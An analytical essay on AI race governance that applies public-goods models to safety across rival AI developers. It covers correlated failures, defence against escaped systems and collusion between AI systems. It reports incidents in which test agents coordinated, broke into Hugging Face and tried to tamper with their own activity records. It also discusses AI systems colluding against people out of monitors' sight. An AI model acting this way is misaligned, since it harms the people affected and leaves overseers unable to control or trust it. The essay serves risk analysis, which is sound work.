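The plan is designed to produce parity. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that companies should publish almost everything about how they train their models, and that other companies and countries should be allowed to catch up. By the time of the pause, several companies in several countries would have comparable systems, so no small group would control the only powerful AI. Parity is therefore mainly a result of restraint in this plan, whereas in the arms-control argument it is a cause.

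Alexander says China might accept an enforced tie because it shares the American fear of losing control of AI and because, being behind, it would improve its position. The American motive is harder to explain, because the United States would give up its lead. Kokotajlo argues that the United States would also protect itself from AI systems that turn on their makers and from a president or company that uses AI to seize power. Nuclear weapons never posed comparable dangers to the country that owned them.

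A tie in AI would not be enough to keep the countries equal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would grow about nine times as much over ten years. The plan therefore limits economic growth from AI as well and confines much of it to zones that all parties can monitor.

Agreements also break down. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal collapsed after several years, the countries would restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Under the plan, each side should therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres if that happens, so that both return to roughly where they began.

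*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the plan, doubts that governments would accept this arrangement, which would give each country the power to cripple the other's economy but no procedure for settling disputes before either used it. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents resolve an argument about a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. The critic also notes that even with equal AI, the countries might not be equally vulnerable, because one economy might depend more on AI chips than the other. If China needed them less, it could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

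The critic also questions whether China would want the deal. The American lead in AI may be only about eight months, and China is ahead in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and much else. A confident government might not think it needed one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid defeat. A supporter of the plan replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the country falling behind usually does. This is a fair answer, but it also means that the side that wants the deal more might change whenever the lead does, and both sides would need to want it at the same time.

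Another objection is that checking how the chips are used would give governments access to most of what passes through AI systems, in an economy that depended on those systems. The plan includes some protection for customers' data, but the critic expects governments to drop it because the deal would work without it. The plan's defenders replied that governments would have even more room for abuse if a few companies raced ahead in secret.

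Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. He notes that its authors individually give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of the plan or something like it at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if countries carried out the plan, but he considers the alternatives worse.

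He has also changed his mind about the first step, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. This argument is most plausible while China is behind and still copying. If Chinese developers caught up and could advance on their own, an American slowdown would give them the lead unless they agreed to slow down as well.

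The plan's openness could eventually undermine its inspections. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter feared that researchers would find and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict publication and have Chinese and American officials watch each other's labs. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it secretly on a few chips. Tracking 98.5% of the world's chips would no longer be enough to prevent that.

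## Whether safety depends on the least careful developer

A safety agreement that covers four of five AI developers could be worth a great deal or very little. If the fifth developer's system could cause a disaster for everyone, precautions by the other four may not be enough. But if the world only needs somebody to discover a good safety technique, it matters much less that the fifth developer isn't trying.

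The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in a 1983 article on public goods, benefits that everyone can enjoy without using them up. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can instead depend on the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest-link case, or on the largest, which he called best-shot.

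### Three ways of combining efforts

If x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual contributions, and X is the amount that everyone gets, the three cases are

Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Cuts to greenhouse gases add up, because a tonne counts the same whoever cuts it. Hirshleifer's weakest-link example was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island. His best-shot example was a ring of missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming nuclear missile, where a single hit is enough. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) adds the example of a country that protects everyone by deflecting an asteroid.

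People have the least reason to shirk in the weakest-link case. Suppose two residents can each build a dyke at a cost of 1, and each gains 2 if the island stays dry. If both dykes are needed, a resident who leaves the work to his neighbour gets flooded. The game is then another stag hunt, in which building is worthwhile if the neighbour is at least 50% likely to build too. In the best-shot case, a single dyke protects them both. Whoever built it would come out 1 ahead and the other 2 ahead, so each would prefer that the other build it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested such predictions on volunteers. As expected, free-riding was lowest in the weakest-link games and highest in the best-shot games.

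The weakest-link case works less well when some people care more than others. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three cases to computer systems that several people maintain. Each person adds effort until another unit would cost more than it is worth to them. Suppose, for example, that x units of effort make a system work with probability 1 − e^(−x). One person values a working system at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort and, on their own, would aim for 99% reliability. The other values it at 10 times the cost and would aim for 90%. In the weakest-link case the system is 90% reliable at best, because the first person gains nothing by doing more than the second. In the other two cases the first person does all the work, and the system is 99% reliable.

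### Sorting the parts of AI safety

Keeping AI systems under control is closest to the weakest-link case, because a system that escaped from one developer could harm people who had dealt only with more careful developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one company's carelessness could also devastate the whole AI industry, and that a disaster becomes more likely as the number of companies grows.

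The comparison with dykes is inexact. A high dyke is useless if the neighbour's is low, whereas each developer's precautions remove a separate source of danger. A careful developer therefore does some good by becoming more careful, even if its rivals do not.

Discovering a safety technique is closest to best-shot, because once one developer finds it, the others can use it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers may invest too little in this research while they wait for others to fund it. The problem may be smaller for the leading developers, which need the research to control their own systems even if rivals benefit without contributing.

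A safety discovery helps everyone only if its owner shares it and the others adopt it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make AI more capable, so a company or a state may keep them secret to protect its lead. Once a technique is published, safety depends more on whether the least careful developer adopts it. A near-tie could make adoption easier, because a technique designed for one developer's system is more likely to work on a rival's if the two systems are similar.

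Defending society against dangerous AI involves several kinds of task, which depend on individual efforts in different ways. Repairing software flaws is closest to a sum, since each repair protects some users. Detecting an attack is often best-shot. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) makes this point about intelligence agencies, any one of which can stop a terrorist plot by uncovering it. Designing a vaccine is also best-shot, but producing and distributing it takes many people. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to give each person the vaccine.

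People can also protect themselves separately. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that nothing stops a resident of Anarchia from building a dyke around his own land. If two people each own half of a square island, one of them can stay dry whatever his neighbour does by building along their shared border as well as his coast, which makes his dyke 50% longer. A hospital can likewise secure its own network without knowing which company's AI might attack it. This works against limited attacks, but private defences would not protect anyone from an AI system that had taken control of the country.

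### Five developers with a 5% risk

Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of a catastrophic failure during takeoff. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If the failures are perfectly correlated, either all five developers fail or none does, and the chance is only 5%.

Between these extremes, part of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all five use. In the middle row of the table, the shared cause has a 2.5% chance of occurring, and each developer's separate risk brings that developer's total risk to 5%.

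| Source of the risk | At least one developer fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 22.6% | About 1 in 3 million |
| Half common, half separate | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| Common cause only | 5% | 5% |

Correlation between developers' failures makes it less likely that at least one developer fails, but more likely that they all fail at once. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, five developers who make the same mistakes are safer than five who make different ones. If the world can survive a failure as long as some developers still have safe systems, shared mistakes are more dangerous than different ones.

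The least careful developer accounts for most of the overall risk when its own risk is much higher than the others'. If four independent developers each have a 1% risk of failure and a fifth has a 20% risk, the chance that at least one fails is 23.2%. Eliminating all risk at the four careful developers would reduce that chance only to 20%, while cutting the fifth developer's risk from 20% to 5% would reduce it to 8.7%.

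However, when developers start out equally careful, no single developer decides the outcome. Suppose a new technique cuts a developer's risk from 5% to 1%.

| Developers that adopt the technique | Chance that at least one of the five fails |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| One | 19.4% |
| Four | 8.7% |
| All five | 4.9% |

The first four adoptions remove most of the danger, which would not happen in a strict weakest-link case. An agreement among four of the five developers would therefore be well worth having, unless the fifth was much more careless than the others or became so because they had slowed down.

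The 5% figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true one. It would probably vary with the number of developers, because competition affects how much care each one takes. A sixth developer could therefore add its own risk and also increase the risk from the other five. Publishing the weights of a capable model could add many more developers.

### What the developers have in common

The leading developers' failures are unlikely to be independent. The companies use similar designs and training methods, and some have bought training examples from the same contractors. If a contractor's staff consistently approved answers that looked right but were wrong, several companies could teach their models to deceive people in the same way. A company that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation, can also copy the rival model's faults along with its abilities.

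Other risks are separate for each company, because each writes much of its own code, chooses its own security measures and decides how long to test. A misconfigured network or an overconfident manager at one company does not mean that another has the same problem.

The incidents of 2026 involved more than one developer. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking hacking tests that each was meant to do alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated with one another, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests with faulty settings. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, which is not a failure and may be a sign of care.

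None of these events was a catastrophe, and they are too few to show how strongly failures are correlated. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases do suggest a common cause, since both companies had trained agents to keep working towards a goal and both lost control of them in hacking tests. But companies may be most likely to notice such behaviour in hacking tests, because the models are already trying to break into something.

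Using the same outside testers could also make developers' failures more correlated. METR investigated the OpenAI incident and had staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks that same year. An evaluator that has worked at both companies can check one for problems it found at the other. But a problem its methods can't detect could go unnoticed at both.

### Raising the lowest standard

In a strict weakest-link case, equally motivated people take the right amount of care without being forced to. Varian shows that their best stable outcome is also the best one for society, however many people are involved. This result doesn't apply to AI developers, because their risks are largely separate. Each developer's precautions also protect all the others, and the developer has no selfish reason to count that benefit.

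*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how this affects the decision to deploy a system. Suppose deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. Success is worth V to the developer, and failure costs each of two developers D. If the rival gets nothing from the developer's success, a developer that counts only its own losses deploys when

V > (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

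Counting both developers' losses raises the requirement to

V > (I + 2·(1 − π)·D) / π

If I is 1, D is 10 and π is 90%, the developer deploys when success is worth more than 2.2, but it should wait until success is worth more than 3.3. It deploys too early even though it fully accounts for its own possible ruin. With five developers, success would need to be worth more than 6.7, and counting the public's losses would raise that threshold further.

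Making a developer pay for the harm it causes could correct this, depending on the rules. In a strict weakest-link case, Varian finds that full compensation for every failure doesn't work, because people who expect compensation have less reason to take care themselves. He recommends that a court set a standard of care and make only those who fall below it pay, which also gives everyone a common level to aim for.

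A fine has little effect on a company that expects to be bankrupt, or on a government that expects to be conquered. A catastrophe could also cause far more damage than any developer can pay for. For the worst risks, inspections before deployment are therefore more promising than payments after a disaster.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the American companies that ran nuclear reactors founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies could act before they have an accident like that. But nuclear utilities mostly served different areas and gave up little by sharing what they knew, while an AI company that lets a rival's inspectors in could lose the race.

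The US government can impose a minimum safety standard on American companies. But China and the United States would have to agree on one, and each would worry that the other was being careless.

### Whether rivals could stop a failed system

A near-tie could also improve safety. If one developer loses control of its AI, rivals' systems that are nearly as good might find the escaped AI, repair the flaws it exploits and help people shut it down. A system that escaped from a developer far ahead of everyone else would face much weaker opposition.

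The next table adds such a defence to the five-developer example. The assumptions are that the remaining safe systems have a fixed chance of stopping those that have failed, and that nothing can stop the failure if all five developers fail together.

| Source of the risk | Chance of disaster if the defence works half the time | If it works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 11.3% | 2.3% |
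| Half common, half separate | 8.4% | 3.7% |
| Common cause only | 5% | 5% |

A single developer with the same 5% risk and no rivals would also have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Five independent developers are safer than one only if the defence works at least 78% of the time. Having several developers therefore does not by itself make the world safer, even when each is as careful as the single developer would be.

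The defence would probably not be so reliable. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) expects good AI systems to fail in many cases, because attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. People would probably trust them least just after another developer had lost control of a similar system.

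The law would restrict the defenders too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares defensive AI with existing kinds of organisation. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little on anyone else's. The police can act more widely, but only within their own country and once someone has broken a law. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. An escaped AI could ignore all these limits. But the defenders would have some advantages, such as public trust, legal access to money and the cooperation of the authorities.

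Stopping a failed system would be easiest if its developer admitted the failure and asked for help. A developer might instead believe that its system was still safe, or want it to win. If an American company's system failed, the US government could order the company to shut it down and let other companies help. If a Chinese system failed, an American attempt to disable it might look like the sabotage that China already feared. The two governments' new channel for discussing AI incidents could help if they trusted what they heard through it.

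Defence would also have to hold in every area where a defeat would be decisive. The article on defence in a multipolar world describes several imperfect layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Three independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks would together stop 99.2%. But if an AI could win through any of four areas, such as hacking, biological weapons, manipulation or control of infrastructure, and tried them all, three layers in each area would give a 96.8% chance of stopping every attack. One layer in each area would give a 41% chance.

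The order in which developers fail also matters. Defenders have better AI than the system they face if the careless developer is behind, but worse AI if the leader fails. In an intelligence explosion, that disadvantage grows even if the defenders stay the same amount of time behind. A near-tie therefore offers the most protection against early failures.

### Safe systems and a bad joint outcome

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that the result could be bad for everyone even if no developer lost control of its AI. In one of his stories, companies gradually hand their management over to AI, and the automated companies trade mainly with one another. They grow so quickly that people can no longer follow what they are doing or agree on how to stop them. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking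 water.

Replacing one company in the story would change little, because a competitor would take over its business. Critch therefore attributes the danger to competition rather than to any particular AI system.

For example, suppose each of five companies can expand in a way that earns its owners 10, but the resulting pollution or lost resources leave the owners of each of the five companies 3 worse off. If all five expand, each company's owners end up 5 worse off (10 − 15). But if one company holds back while the other four expand, its owners end up 12 worse off (4 × 3), so an AI system that faithfully served them would advise them to expand.

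The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that this could lead to human extinction without a failure of alignment. AI systems that really served their owners would warn them of the danger and help them negotiate a way out. In the example, the owners would all be better off if they agreed not to expand, and capable AI should make that agreement easier to write and enforce.

The reply is convincing for companies under a working government, which can limit pollution by law, as governments have done before. It is less convincing for rival states, which may all see the danger and still distrust one another. Advice doesn't help much when every government already knows it would be better off if they all stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI systems which don't seek power may lose influence to those that do, so competition could end in catastrophe even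 with aligned systems.

Speed is probably the main point of disagreement. People have often managed to regulate harmful competition, but it has usually taken decades. If takeoff lasted 17 months, Critch's process would also have to do its damage quickly, and physical resources can't run out as fast as software improves. The more immediate danger is that governments and companies hand important decisions to AI during takeoff because their rivals have done so, and then can't regain control of them.

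### Collusion between AI systems

The hope that one developer's AI would stop another's also assumes that the two systems won't cooperate against people. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, they do. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems wouldn't need to be much more intelligent than people to be dangerous. Systems of roughly human ability could have the advantage if they worked together, outnumbered people and controlled more resources.

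The OpenAI incident shows that AI agents can coordinate even when their developer intends them to work separately. But all of those agents came from one company, so they had much the same training and the same task. The incident is not evidence that OpenAI's agents would cooperate with Google's or DeepSeek's, which might have different goals.

Eric Drexler argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that developers can make collusion among AI systems difficult by using systems with different training and tasks, limiting what the systems can say to one another, and rewarding them for finding faults in each other's work. A system that tried to collude would then risk approaching another that would report it.

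If each of five systems has an independent 30% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one reports it is 83%. Detection is therefore a best-shot problem, because one report is enough, while the plotters face a weakest-link problem, because every system must stay silent. But if the five systems were trained so similarly that they would all make the same choice, the chance of a report would still be 30%. Shared training methods could therefore weaken this protection, just as they weaken the defence against a failed system.

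Plotters might also avoid the systems most likely to report them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubts that people could keep superintelligent systems divided. He thinks such systems might be able to predict which of them would keep a bargain by reasoning about one another's code, without exchanging messages that people could intercept. Nobody has shown that AI systems can do this with models as large and opaque as today's. Drexler's safeguards are therefore more credible early in takeoff than late.

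Rival developers have two advantages in preventing collusion between their AI systems. Each has a strong reason to look for signs that the other's AI has influenced its own, and they are less likely to give the systems a direct way to communicate. Both advantages would shrink if the developers merged or let their automated researchers work together on safety.
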